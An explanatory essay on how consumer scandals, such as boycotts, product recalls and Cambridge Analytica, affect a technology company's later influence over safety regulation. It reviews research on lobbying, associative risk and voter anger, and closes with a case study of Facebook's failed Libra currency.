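# How Consumer Controversies Affect a Technology Company's Later Influence over Safety Rules

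## What a company's influence over safety rules consists of, and how a scandal could reduce it

Technology companies help write the rules that govern them. Their staff testify to legislatures, answer consultations, submit draft clauses and campaign against bills they dislike. Officials listen because the companies understand the technology, employ many people and run services that voters enjoy. Sometimes a company's product sets off a consumer-facing controversy, a public dispute over harm or misconduct linked to something that ordinary people use. For example, a company that trains advanced AI models may want a say in rules on catastrophic risk (mass death or comparable damage) in the same year that parents blame its chatbot for harm to a child.

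A dispute over a company's chatbot can reduce its influence over rules on catastrophic risk, even though the two subjects involve different harms, different experts and often different committees. Legislators deal with the same company on both subjects, and usually associate it with one well-known chief executive, so a judgement they form in one hearing can affect how they treat the company in another.

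### Being heard, blocking a rule, shaping a rule

Influence over a rule can mean that officials hear the company, that the company can block the rule, or that it can shape the text. A company can lose any one of these and keep the others, so a claim about each needs its own evidence.

Access, or being heard, is the chance to put a case to officials through meetings, invited testimony or advisory roles. If a scandal has reduced a company's access, official diaries should show fewer meetings with it than before, and fewer than with comparable companies over the same months. Invitations to advise on a rule show access, but a simple count of appearances can mislead, because a chief executive may spend whole days in front of committees after a scandal, answering for the harm, and get no chance to discuss anything else.

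Blocking means stopping, delaying or repealing a rule that the company opposes. The clearest sign that the company has lost some of this power is that a bill it defeated before the scandal passes afterwards, over the same objections and with roughly the same legislators voting. Successful blocking often leaves no record, though, because a legislator who expects a hard fight may never introduce the bill.

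A company shapes a rule when it gets its preferred wording into the version that passes. Researchers can look for this by comparing the company's requests with the bill before and after the scandal and with the final act. A match between a request and the final act is weak evidence of influence, because the sponsor may have wanted the same clause anyway. A clause that only the company had requested is stronger evidence if it disappears from the draft soon after the scandal breaks.

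### Where the influence comes from

Much of a company's influence over safety rules starts with knowledge. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) model lobbying as a grant in kind, in which lobbyists supply chosen legislators with policy information, political intelligence and labour. On this account, the company adds staff time to a project the legislator is already pursuing, rather than buying votes or persuading opponents. A legislator who needs no persuading can therefore keep using the company's drafts even if a scandal damages its reputation for honesty.

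A company's knowledge gives it the most influence when nobody else is paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on who may buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. He called this pattern "quiet politics" and argued that it depends mainly on salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue when they judge politicians. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of his book on the subject, Culpepper (2010) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He argues that if neither voters nor the media care about takeover law, a party gains nothing by building up its own expertise or fighting managers, so legislators defer to the people who know the subject.

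A study by Mark A. Smith supports the same conclusion. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side. The details of safety rules for a complicated technology seem well suited to quiet politics, because few voters will ever hold a view on a testing protocol or a reporting deadline.

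Companies use money to pay lobbyists and, in some countries, to fund election campaigns. How much influence the money buys directly is less clear. In the field he studied, Culpepper attributes managers' influence to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and explicitly not to campaign donations.

Some technology companies also draw political strength from consumers who rely on their services and will defend them. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) calls this platform power. A company may benefit from it without doing anything, because politicians anticipate the anger of people who would lose next-day delivery or a search engine. It can also mobilise users openly. When California moved to make online retailers collect sales tax, Amazon put millions of dollars into a referendum campaign against the law, and called it off once legislators agreed to a year's delay.

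Platform power has limits that matter for safety rules. The company's users must be voters where the rule is made. Culpepper and Thelen point out that Airbnb struggled in New York because its customers were scattered around the world while its opponents lived in the city. Regulators and courts also feel less pressure from users than elected politicians do. And users have a reason to object only if the rule threatens something they like. A requirement to test a system before release may cost the company a lot of money without any customer noticing, which leaves the company unable to rally its users against the rule.

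Finally, a company's economic weight gives it influence, because governments want jobs and investment and fear that the company will take them elsewhere. Political scientists call this structural power. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes it as mutual dependence, since the company also needs the government. His example from Hungary suggests that public anger does more harm to companies the government depends on less. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but kept its bargains with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its growth model.

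### How a scandal could reduce it

A scandal reduces a company's influence most directly by making politicians embarrassed to be associated with it. A politician who takes a discredited company's donation, or invites its chief executive to advise, may share in the discredit. The management scholars Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner call this associative risk, and they have measured it in companies facing consumer boycotts. In an interview with Brooks, *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, Werner compares a campaign contribution to an option that a company buys now and exercises when it needs help. If a politician refuses the contribution, the company has no option to exercise later, and in time it loses its "seat at the table". Because the risk comes from being seen with the company, it should reduce public invitations more than private calls. It should also be greater near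 elections, when politicians are careful about whom they associate with, as Knowledge at Wharton notes in introducing its interview with McDonnell.

A scandal can also make the company's testimony less believable, especially if the company hid a product's failure. A legislator then has reason to doubt its other statements, including those about technology that had no part in the harm. A failure that the company reported promptly reflects mainly on its engineering.

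A scandal may make voters start to care about technology regulation. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested this by twice surveying 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The first survey recorded their views. In the second, some participants read an article on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users, and the others read a neutral article about a retailer. On a five-point scale, the scandal article raised the importance participants personally attached to technology regulation by 0.44 points. It raised support for regulation in all four countries, including by 0.10 points in Britain and 0.32 in the United States. Anger accounted for almost the whole effect, and people on the left and right reacted similarly. Among centrists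 and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% in the first survey to 50% in the second.

The article in the experiment was about privacy, while the questions measuring support for regulation also covered false content and trading innovation for regulation, so anger over one harm did seem to increase support for rules more broadly. But Culpepper and colleagues measured opinion just after people had read the damning article, so the experiment doesn't show how long the anger lasts or whether legislators act on it. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have made readers angrier than the data breach alone would have.

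A scandal can draw public attention to a particular issue and make people distrust the company involved. For example, a scandal over chatbots and children may increase attention to child safety but not to rules on AI and biological weapons. In that case, only the distrust would carry over to debates about the weapons rules.

A company that relies on platform power loses its main protection when users feel cheated and stop defending it. Culpepper and Thelen expect this to happen when an issue sets users' interests directly against the company's, or when events lead people to think as citizens instead of as customers. They predict that companies that lose consumers' confidence will lose regulatory fights even if they keep their market share. Their example is Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure that US and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data through the big internet companies.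 The European Parliament was then working on a privacy law that had attracted heavy corporate lobbying but little public attention, and they write that the outrage helped to strengthen the law considerably. They offer this case as an illustration, not a systematic test, and add that angry consumers have "short memories".

Partners may leave as well. Companies seldom lobby alone, and trade associations, allied firms, universities and charities lend them credibility they could not get on their own. An ally whose interests differ a little from the company's has a good reason to leave once the association becomes harmful. Culpepper's 2021 article describes how this kind of split happened in British banking. When it became clear after the financial crisis that the government would impose harsh structural reforms, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for terms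 that suited its own structure, which gave ministers the chance to play them off against one another.

### An illustration of lost credibility

This example uses invented numbers to show how distrust could affect even a legislator who bears the company no grudge. Suppose the legislator thinks a proposed rule is 40% likely to be unworkable. If the rule is unworkable, the company always says so. If the rule is workable, a trusted company still calls it unworkable 20% of the time, because it would like to avoid the rule, and a distrusted company does so 80% of the time.

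Imagine a hundred such rules. Forty are unworkable, and either company objects to all forty. Of the sixty workable rules, the trusted company objects to twelve and the distrusted company to forty-eight. The legislator hears an objection and asks how often objections like it turn out to be right:

- Trusted company: 40 / (40 + 12) = 77%
- Distrusted company: 40 / (40 + 48) = 45%

Both companies made the same statement, and it may be true in both cases. A legislator who will amend the rule if it seems more likely than not to fail will do so after hearing from the trusted company, but not the distrusted one. The distrusted company raised the legislator's estimate of the chance of failure by only five percentage points, which gives the legislator little reason to spend an hour meeting with it. So a company that is no longer believed can also lose access, even if nobody would be embarrassed to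 meet with it.

A discredited company's warning can carry more weight than the trusted company's complaint did if the warning goes against the company's own interest. Suppose a company with a poor reputation says that its technology is dangerous and needs binding tests that will cost it money, and the legislator had put the chance of such danger at 40%. The company might admit a real danger only half the time, but it has little reason to invent one, so suppose it gives a false warning 5% of the time when there is no danger. Out of a hundred cases, the legislator would hear twenty true warnings and three false ones, so a warning raises the estimated chance of danger to 87%.

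This works only if the legislator accepts that the warning is costly to the company. Large companies can sometimes withstand a rule that would ruin their smaller rivals, and critics then suspect regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry, often its biggest firms, instead of the public. If the legislator thinks the company would issue the same warning 40% of the time when there is no danger, because it stands to gain from the rule, the warning raises the legislator's estimate of the chance of danger from 40% to 45%, the same change as with the distrusted company's objection. A scandal can create this suspicion by giving people a reason to look for a hidden motive.

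### What works in the company's favour

Associative risk depends on visibility, and companies can make their political activity less visible. McDonnell and Werner (2017) found in *Into the Dark* that after boycotts, the targeted companies' political action committees, the registered funds through which US companies organise campaign donations, gave significantly less. The companies' chief executives personally donated more, and the companies spent more on lobbying, which US law required them to disclose in much less detail.

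Companies can also make their lobbying less visible by working through trade associations. When the European Union began debating stricter exhaust standards in 2020, Volkswagen, which had already been through an emissions scandal, made no public statement and opposed the rules through two industry associations. Toenshoff (2026), in *Collective irresponsibility*, interprets this as reputation management. In Toenshoff's survey experiment, people who learned that one airline had lobbied against climate policy were 28 percentage points more likely to choose its greener rival, while people who learned only that an airline association had done so did not switch. The participants were consumers. Officials know more about which companies are behind an association, but they may still be comfortable meeting with it.

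The rise in lobbying expenditure suggests a cruder way to respond to a scandal, by spending more on political influence. More lobbyists can reach more offices, and a company that can finance a campaign against a legislator does not need that legislator's good opinion. This spending does more to protect the company's power to block safety rules than to restore belief in what it says.

Concessions can end a controversy before it spreads. Werner told Brooks that about a quarter of the boycotts that get national media attention win something from the company. A company that withdraws a feature or accepts a modest bill gives politicians a result to announce and rejoins the negotiation. Partisanship may also help a company keep its influence. Corporate scandals usually anger both left and right, but Culpepper says in an interview with Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling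 Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, that this pattern does not hold when the issue or the company's leader is already a partisan symbol. Such a company may lose influence with one party and keep it with the other.

For safety rules, the most important way a company can keep influence after a scandal is by helping to write the law that the scandal may produce. Public anger tends to focus on whether there will be a law, while the definitions and exemptions still get little attention. California's 2018 privacy law is an example. After Cambridge Analytica, Culpepper told Gultasli, the property developer Alastair McTaggart pushed for a referendum on strong privacy protections. Technology companies, faced with a vote they might lose, negotiated a compromise with legislators. They could no longer block a law, but they kept some power to shape it. That power was limited, because when later amendments threatened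 to weaken the law, McTaggart went back to the voters in 2020 and won provisions against diluting it.

Culpepper regards scandals as "temporary punctuations" in a longer period of business dominance. His oldest example is American meatpacking. By his account, about 200 food-hygiene bills failed between 1880 and 1900, and regulation came only after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the industry in 1906. The meatpackers stayed powerful afterwards, but were now subject to rules they had long blocked.

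### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The meatpacking story also shows the main difficulty in identifying a scandal's effect. By 1906, as Culpepper himself says, many in both American parties had come to think the great industrial trusts were too powerful. The novel may have broken the industry's hold on Congress, or it may only have triggered a change that the new public mood would have brought about anyway. The same doubt applies to European privacy law, since the Parliament's draft was well advanced before Snowden's disclosures.

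Culpepper and colleagues cite the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who found that scandals are more likely to break out around politicians whose approval is already low, because opponents then risk less by publicising them. Something similar probably holds for companies. A journalist deciding whether to spend a month investigating a harmful product will consider whether readers are ready to be angry with its maker. If so, some of the influence that a company seems to lose through a scandal was already declining, and that decline helped cause the scandal.

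Market power also makes it harder to isolate a scandal's effect on a company's influence. A dominant company can harm more users, attracts more press coverage and gives legislators more reason to regulate it, with or without a scandal. A change of government around the time of a scandal can replace every official the company knew, which would reduce its influence for a separate reason. It can also help the company keep its influence despite the scandal if its allies take office.

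The most useful comparison would be between a company that had a scandal and a rival with similar interests that did not. It would track both companies' influence with the same legislators, during the same months, over a rule unrelated to the scandal. Such pairs are rare. A scandal big enough to make one company lose its influence often leads legislators to distrust its rivals too, and then the comparison understates the damage.

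## What studies of many companies found

Consumer boycotts let researchers roughly compare a company in trouble with a similar one that is not. Newspapers record when a boycott begins, and researchers can usually find a comparable company that nobody was boycotting at the time. In *Blacklisted Businesses* (Administrative Science Quarterly, 2016), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner used 203 American boycotts in this way to study whether politicians pull back from a company after activists publicly accuse it of wrongdoing. They measured this by the campaign donations politicians returned, the company's appearances at congressional hearings and the government contracts it won.

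The boycotted companies did worse on all three measures. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that refunded donations almost doubled and that lost contracts averaged roughly $167 million in a single quarter, though a few very large government suppliers may have pushed up that average. Appearances at hearings, the measure closest to access, also fell, but McDonnell gave no figure for the drop. Any companies that Congress summoned to answer for a scandal would have raised the count, so ordinary invitations may have fallen by more than the total did.

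### How the boycott study worked

McDonnell and Werner (2015) describe the method in detail in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, an earlier version that covers only donations. They searched the six largest US newspapers from 1990 to 2007 and found 213 boycotts of 253 publicly traded companies, 203 of which had complete financial data. They paired each of those 203 with a company in the same industry that had similar assets and a similar standing in Fortune magazine's ranking of the most admired companies. For both companies, they compared the quarter before the boycott with the quarter after it, so for a boycott that began in May, they compared January to March with July to September. The election calendar can't easily explain a rise in refunds at only the boycotted company, because both companies went through the same months.

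The share of donations that politicians refunded to boycotted companies' political action committees (PACs) roughly doubled, rising by 1.6 percentage points. Politicians returned about $3,200 of every $100,000 donated, instead of $1,600. The PACs also gave about 1.6% less in total.

These changes are small, but McDonnell and Werner treat them as lower bounds, since a company that expects a refusal will not offer money and campaigns are reluctant to return it. However, a PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so returning a donation is a gesture that costs a politician little.

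Refunds are still useful evidence because only the politician can decide to return the money. A fall in donations or testimony could also mean that the company was trying to avoid attention. After BP's oil spill in 2010, the Texas congressman Charlie Gonzalez said it made sense for everyone if a company under scrutiny suspended its donations for a while.

The boycotts concerned many grievances. Activists targeted Nike over child labour in its supply chain, and the National Rifle Association called for a boycott of a company that stopped employees from bringing guns into its car park. Neither dispute was about a product that injured its user, so applying the results to a company whose car or chatbot has hurt someone requires assuming that disputes over injuries have similar effects.

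### What made the effect larger or smaller

The average hides a lot of variation. About 70% of the boycotts appeared in only one newspaper article, and those boycotts had no detectable effect on refunds. McDonnell and Werner divided the sample in several other ways:

| Feature | Boycotts followed by more refunds (rise in share refunded) | Boycotts with no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Two or more articles (3.4 points) | One article |
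| Issue | Named by the public in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem (2.1 points) | Not named in the poll |
| Target | Parent company (2.0 points) | Subsidiary or brand |
| Company's standing | Not on Fortune's most-admired list (2.9 points) | On the list |
| Industry | Unregulated (1.8 points) | Regulated |
| Publicity in the next six months | No press releases about good works (2.1 points) | At least one such release |

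Each figure compares a group of boycotted companies with companies that had no boycott, not with the other group in the same row. The differences between the two groups are therefore less certain than they look in the table.

McDonnell and Werner had predicted the result for regulated industries, reasoning that politicians already know a good deal about the companies they oversee, so one boycott does little to change their minds. Something similar seems to happen when voters judge candidates. Funck and McCabe (2022), cited by Culpepper and colleagues, found that a scandal made people 12 to 26 percentage points less likely to vote for a candidate if they knew only the candidate's party, but often had no effect if they knew much more. If legislators judge companies in the same way, a scandal should hurt a young technology company more than an established one whose industry they have overseen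 for decades.

Giving in to the activists did not seem to help. About 23% of the boycotted companies conceded, and the rise in their refunds fell just short of statistical significance, while refunds to companies that held out did not clearly rise. McDonnell and Werner suggest that conceding confirms the accusation, which a press release about charity work does not do. But they also cite earlier research showing that companies are more likely to concede when a boycott threatens their image. The companies that conceded may already have been in more trouble, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether conceding is a good idea.

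Most of the extra refunds came from Democrats, McDonnell said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. McDonnell argues that a tie to a disgraced company embarrasses Republicans less because voters already expect them to be close to business. That may be right for 1990 to 2007, when the boycotts took place, but it applies less well to companies whose chief executives have since become partisan figures.

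### Moving to less visible channels

Politicians have some reason to fear guilt by association. *Corporate Political Power* (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) cites a study which found that donations to non-profit groups that had openly worked with BP fell significantly after the 2010 oil spill. If politicians face the same danger, a company with a bad reputation should find it easier to deal with them in ways that leave no public record.

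Shanor and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1999 to 2009. They calculated how much of each company's combined spending on lobbying and PAC donations went to donations. Donations are easier to trace than lobbying because the public record names the politician who received them, while a lobbying report might say only that the company had approached the Senate about tax. To measure reputation, they used a research firm's ratings, calculated as the number of a company's strengths minus the number of its failings in seven areas, including products, treatment of employees and environmental record.

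Companies with good reputations (one standard deviation above the average) had a donation share about 25% higher than companies with bad ones (one standard deviation below). The average share was 19% of a company's recorded political spending, so this is roughly the difference between 21% and 17%. When a single company's reputation improved by one standard deviation, its donation share rose by about 14%. Companies with few recorded failings had a share 40% higher than companies with many, while recorded strengths made no clear difference.

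Shanor and colleagues describe these models as correlational, and there are two further reasons for caution. First, the correlation in the raw data is very slightly negative (−0.06) and turns positive only after they adjust for company size, industry, past spending and several other factors. Some adjustment is reasonable, because big companies attract more praise and criticism and also lobby more, but the finding depends on adjusting correctly. Second, a company with many failings probably faces more bills and investigations, so it has more to lobby about even if politicians are still willing to take its money.

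Their second test deals with part of this problem. They examined 17,314 campaign donations by chief executives of the same companies and found that about 13% of the public records either left out the donor's employer or gave a different job. One record listed the head of a $7 billion company as a "Race Car Owner". The worse a company's reputation, the more of its chief executive's donations had a missing or misleading employer, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation. A greater need for lobbying can't explain this, because the label doesn't change the donation. It is less clear who hid the employer, because the donor supplies the information and the campaign reports it.

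These results fit McDonnell and Werner's finding that, after boycotts, companies shifted away from PAC donations and towards lobbying and chief executives' personal donations. Werner told Brooks that donations also rose among people the researchers took to be chief executives' family members because they shared a surname and address.

A good reputation also seems to help companies gain access to government through public channels. *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (Werner, 2015) found that Congress is more likely to invite companies with better reputations to testify, according to a summary by Shanor and colleagues. They also cite Caroline Flammer's finding that the federal government favours reputable companies when it awards contracts. So a company can lose some access through a gradual decline in its reputation, even without a boycott or scandal.

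The boycott data and the S&P 500 data both end before 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies to spend their own funds on elections. Since then, companies have been able to give to super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A politician who can refuse a company's donation can't refuse the help of an advertisement that a super PAC has already run. Shanor and colleagues point out that this route costs more, because candidates can buy television time at a discount and outside groups can't. Even so, a study that repeated the refund test today could find that politicians are just as embarrassed but that the company loses much less influence.

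Some companies also hide their political donations completely. Shanor and colleagues checked their measure against two accidental leaks of donor names. The first, in 2011, came from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, and the second, in 2014, came from the Republican Governors Association. Donation shares were 50% lower for companies on the 2011 list than for other companies, and 32% lower for those on the 2014 list, which means that companies that relied more on lobbying were also more likely to be giving in secret.

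### Companies that lobby less

Lobbying protects a company from embarrassment only while journalists ignore it. In a 2024 study in the Strategic Management Journal, Jinsil Kim, Miranda Welbourne Eleazar and Seung-Hyun Lee examined what happens when journalists pay attention. They used 3,747 observations of carmakers' safety recalls in the United States between 2008 and 2022, and interviewed 15 lobbyists and heads of external affairs.

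Carmakers have a strong financial reason to lobby over recalls. According to the Strategic Management Society, earlier research found that an extra $417,014 spent on lobbying was associated with one fewer recall, and a recall costs about $12 million by a cautious estimate. On those figures, a dollar of lobbying would save almost $29. Lobbying helped Toyota avoid $100 million in penalties in 2010, when it was recalling cars over unintended acceleration. But the press found out, and a spokesman for Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, accused the company of lobbying for softer regulation to protect its profits.

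Kim and colleagues found that carmakers often gave up these savings. In the quarter after bad press about a recall, a carmaker was less likely to lobby on recall-related issues, according to a release carried by Newswise. People in the industry told the researchers that they watch the coverage of their lobbying and, if it becomes too hostile, pull back until the crisis passes. The Strategic Management Society's summary gives the direction of this change but not its size.

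This finding may be consistent with the rise in lobbying spending after boycotts, because the two studies measured different things. McDonnell and Werner counted all of a company's lobbying spending, while Kim and colleagues looked at whether a carmaker lobbied on the subject of the bad press. A company could easily drop the embarrassing subject for a few months while spending more on everything else. If so, a company in trouble over a consumer product would temporarily stop lobbying on consumer protection but keep working on rules about other subjects that get less public attention.

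Disclosure rules may also help explain the difference. Werner told Brooks that companies in the boycott study had to report their lobbying only every six months. By the later years of the recall study, lobbyists were filing quarterly reports, so a journalist could check much sooner whether a carmaker was lobbying about a defect in the news. Another possible explanation is the kind of accusation. A company facing a boycott over its suppliers can lobby on tax without looking callous, but a carmaker that lobbies to limit a recall appears to be putting its costs ahead of its customers' lives.

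The carmakers chose to stay away, apparently expecting to return once the coverage died down, so their absence doesn't show whether officials had stopped listening. This makes a loss of access hard to measure, because an official's diary would show fewer meetings whether companies stayed away or officials turned them down.

### How voters react

Associative risk depends on what voters think. The best evidence on how a technology scandal changes voters' views comes from an experiment in which Culpepper and colleagues showed people an article about Cambridge Analytica. However, they asked participants about regulation, not about politicians with ties to the company.

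The polling company YouGov ran the first survey in March 2023 and invited the same people back ten days later. About 72% returned, leaving roughly a thousand in each of the four countries. The scandal article increased support for regulation among Americans, and by significantly more than in Britain. The researchers had not expected an increase among Americans, since the biggest technology companies are American. The importance that people attached to the issue rose most in France and the United States, by 0.55 points on the five-point scale.

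Most of the new support came from people who had not been angry with technology companies before. The scandal article raised support for regulation by 0.32 points among people who reported little anger in the first survey, and by 0.13 points among those who were already angry. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss its critics as people who were already hostile to the industry.

Culpepper and colleagues found that anger accounted for almost the whole effect, but this may be an overestimate. They assigned the articles at random, but could not do the same with anger. The articles that angered readers also informed them, and those who learned the most may have become both angrier and more supportive of regulation. The statistical method would then overstate anger's role.

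The article also made people more willing to sign a petition, join a protest, contact their representative or look for more information about technology policy. This effect was clear in Germany and the United States, but not in France or Britain. Many of the people who came to see the issue as more important had previously shown little interest in acting on it and had low trust in government. Culpepper and colleagues think scandals may engage people who normally ignore politics. However, the article may not have caused all of this pattern, because people who give an unusually low answer in one survey tend to give a higher one in the next.

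People also do not always act on their intentions. The researchers measured intentions in the same survey in which people read the article, and did not check later whether anyone had contacted a representative.

### How long the loss lasts

McDonnell and Werner followed companies for longer in their boycott study, tracking refunds for four quarters before and after each boycott. The gap between boycotted companies and their counterparts opened in the quarter the boycott began, then narrowed, but had not closed a year later. They describe this as suggestive because their main test covered only the first quarter after the boycott. They did not follow hearings or contracts in that version of the study.

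A major technology law can take much longer than a year to pass, so a company that suffers a scandal while legislators are first discussing a bill may have recovered by the time they settle the final text. If the same scandal breaks a few weeks before the vote, the company could lose a clause it had spent years negotiating. An average over many boycotts can't show this difference, because it leaves out what legislators were working on at the time.

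Old scandals can also make people angry again. Culpepper and colleagues ran their experiment five years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and one article about it was enough. A company's opponents can presumably revive that anger whenever a relevant bill comes up, if they can get the press to retell the story.

Boycotts may have shorter effects now than in the years McDonnell and Werner studied. In UT Austin News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017), Werner writes that the big newspapers reported only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, while a single campaign against Donald Trump later called for boycotts of more than 50 companies in about 200 days. Werner argues that each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed because the public can't keep up, and warns that even a successful one may be "a hollow or temporary victory", since companies switch to methods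 that are harder to trace.

### Whether the damage reaches other subjects, or the rules themselves

None of these studies compared the text of a safety rule before and after a scandal, so they can't show whether a company lost the power to shape one. The closest evidence is a study by Hiatt and Park (2013), described by McDonnell and Werner, of regulators' decisions on whether to approve genetically modified plants. Public protests against a product made regulators significantly less likely to approve it and more attentive to whether powerful companies and groups in the industry supported it. A company under attack may therefore keep some influence if respected allies speak for it. But the protests were about the same products that the regulators were judging, so the study doesn't show how a protest about one product affects a decision about another.

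The boycott study gives some indirect evidence on that question. Only one of the 213 boycotts was about a company's political activity. The others were about matters such as working conditions, yet politicians responded by returning donations that had no particular connection with the complaint. So the damage did spread beyond the original subject, at least to donations. But returned donations are a poor test of distrust, because a politician may still believe everything the company says about engineering and may only want to keep its name off a list of donors.

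The evidence from voters is weaker than it first appears. Culpepper and colleagues asked about more than privacy, but the published effect on support for regulation is an average across four answers. Much of the increase could come from a large change on privacy, the subject of the article, with little change on the other questions.

When activists named only a subsidiary or brand rather than the parent company, politicians did not return noticeably more of the parent's donations, even though the same executives usually controlled its political strategy. McDonnell and Werner think many politicians and voters may not have known who owned the brand. If so, whether a scandal hurts a company in an unrelated debate depends partly on whether the people in that debate connect the company with the product. The connection is easy to make when the two share a name or when the same chief executive speaks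 for both.

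## Facebook's failed digital currency, 2019 to 2022

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it hoped billions of people would use. The company was then settling an investigation into a major privacy scandal. Libra never launched, but the scandal may not fully explain why. At congressional hearings on the project, members explained their objections at length, and many of those objections would have applied to any company.

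### The Cambridge Analytica scandal

Aleksandr Kogan's personality quiz app collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their Facebook friends. The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data to profile voters, and the press exposed this in March 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation that year, according to The Washington Times (2019).

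The penalties came just as Congress took up Libra. *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC* (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019) reported the settlement on 12 July 2019, four days before the Senate's hearing on the currency. The FTC (2019) formally announced the settlement on 24 July, saying that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their own information. According to Next TV's *FTC Levies $5 Billion Facebook Fine*, the FTC also sued Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive and Kogan. Facebook paid another $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, for misleading investors about the misuse of user data (*Facebook's $5B FTC penalty after Cambridge Analytica*).

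### What Libra was and whose approval it needed

Libra was a planned stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value. A reserve would back every coin in circulation with safe assets of equal value, spread across several major currencies. David Marcus, a former president of PayPal who ran the project for Facebook, told senators that a daughter who sends $200 to her mother abroad loses an average of $14 to fees. With Libra, she could send the money by phone for almost nothing.

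A body in Geneva called the Libra Association would manage the reserve and write the rules. Its 28 founders, including Facebook, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, planned to expand it to 100 members. Facebook would have one vote and would own Calibra, one of several competing digital wallets in which people could keep their coins. Marcus expected Facebook to profit mainly because easier payments would lead small businesses to buy more advertising.

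No single US agency had the job of approving such a currency. Marcus told the July hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Facebook's Proposed Digital Currency and Data Privacy Considerations* (2019), that the association would register with FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit, and that Calibra would also answer to the FTC, the Treasury's sanctions office and state regulators. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, listed nine financial agencies and asked which would have a say. Marcus said that was not for Facebook to decide. Carolyn Maloney asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, the same question at the October hearing, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *An Examination of Facebook and Its Impact* (2020), and he answered that it was probably all of them, for different things.

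Zuckerberg also promised that Facebook would not take part in a launch anywhere in the world without the appropriate US approvals, even where the law did not require them. The promise was meant to reassure Congress, but it let several agencies stop Libra by withholding their agreement. Libra's failure therefore shows how hard it was for Facebook to get permission. That is a tougher test of influence than blocking a safety rule, because a company that wants to block a rule benefits when officials do nothing.

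### What members of Congress objected to

At least ten of the seventeen senators who questioned Marcus raised Facebook's past conduct. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would be "crazy to give them a chance to experiment with people's bank accounts". Brian Schatz, another Democrat, asked why "Facebook, of all companies", should do this after its last couple of years. Martha McSally, a Republican, also said, "I do not trust Facebook". When Marcus began to describe how competing wallets would work, she replied that the core issue was trust, not the technical details.

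Cambridge Analytica was only part of this record. Only Marcus mentioned it by name in the oral questioning, apparently as an example of a problem Facebook had fixed. Brown and McSally cited the $5 billion settlement. Other complaints concerned Russian interference in the 2016 election, the spread of propaganda before the mass killings in Myanmar, and Facebook's habit of buying or copying its rivals. By 2019 senators had so many grievances that it is hard to say how much difference any one scandal made.

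Marcus answered that people "will not have to trust Facebook", since it would be one of a hundred members and anyone could choose another company's wallet. Brown replied that no other member could reach two billion people. Chris Van Hollen accepted that trust in Facebook might not matter, but thought the harder question was whether any private association could be accountable enough to run a world currency.

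Van Hollen's objection would have applied to a company with a spotless record, and so would several others:

- **Crime and sanctions.** Catherine Cortez Masto, a former state attorney general, asked who would block payments by people under US sanctions. Libra's head of policy had said on a podcast that the association would leave this to the businesses that exchanged Libra for ordinary money.
- **Financial stability.** Jon Tester wanted to know what would happen if everyone tried to withdraw at once, as bank customers had done in earlier crises. Marcus said the reserve would cover every coin, but Libra had no equivalent of government deposit insurance.
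- **Control over money.** Tom Cotton asked how Libra would affect the dollar's position as the world's main reserve currency, which allows the United States to impose sanctions that reach almost every country.

Facebook's record made some of these general objections more serious. When Tester asked how Calibra would keep criminals out, he pointed to Facebook's weak efforts against bad actors on its social network. Any wallet company would have promised to check its customers' identities, but Facebook had to convince people who had already heard other promises from it.

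Several Republicans were more open to the idea. Pat Toomey thought it "wildly premature" to "strangle this baby in the crib", Thom Tillis thought American regulation could produce a gold standard for digital payments, and Mike Rounds saw "huge potential". Support for digital currencies did not always extend to Facebook launching one. John Kennedy agreed with Toomey about encouraging innovation, but then spent most of his time accusing the company of lying about Russia.

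In October, Zuckerberg conceded much of this at the start of his testimony to the House committee, saying, "I am not the ideal messenger for this right now." Maxine Waters, the chairwoman, wanted Facebook to stop work on Libra until it had dealt with its existing failures on housing discrimination, competition, privacy and elections. Nydia Velázquez directly connected Cambridge Analytica to Libra. Facebook had promised to keep Calibra's financial data separate from its social network, and she asked why anyone should believe it. She reminded Zuckerberg that Facebook, while buying the messaging service WhatsApp, had told European regulators it would be very difficult to combine the two companies' data, and had then linked the two 18 months later. The European Union had fined Facebook for giving incorrect or misleading information, but Zuckerberg denied having lied.

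That was the best evidence against Facebook's credibility, because Facebook had made almost the same promise to regulators whose approval it was seeking. A scandal about election advertising was much weaker evidence of whether Calibra would keep financial data separate.

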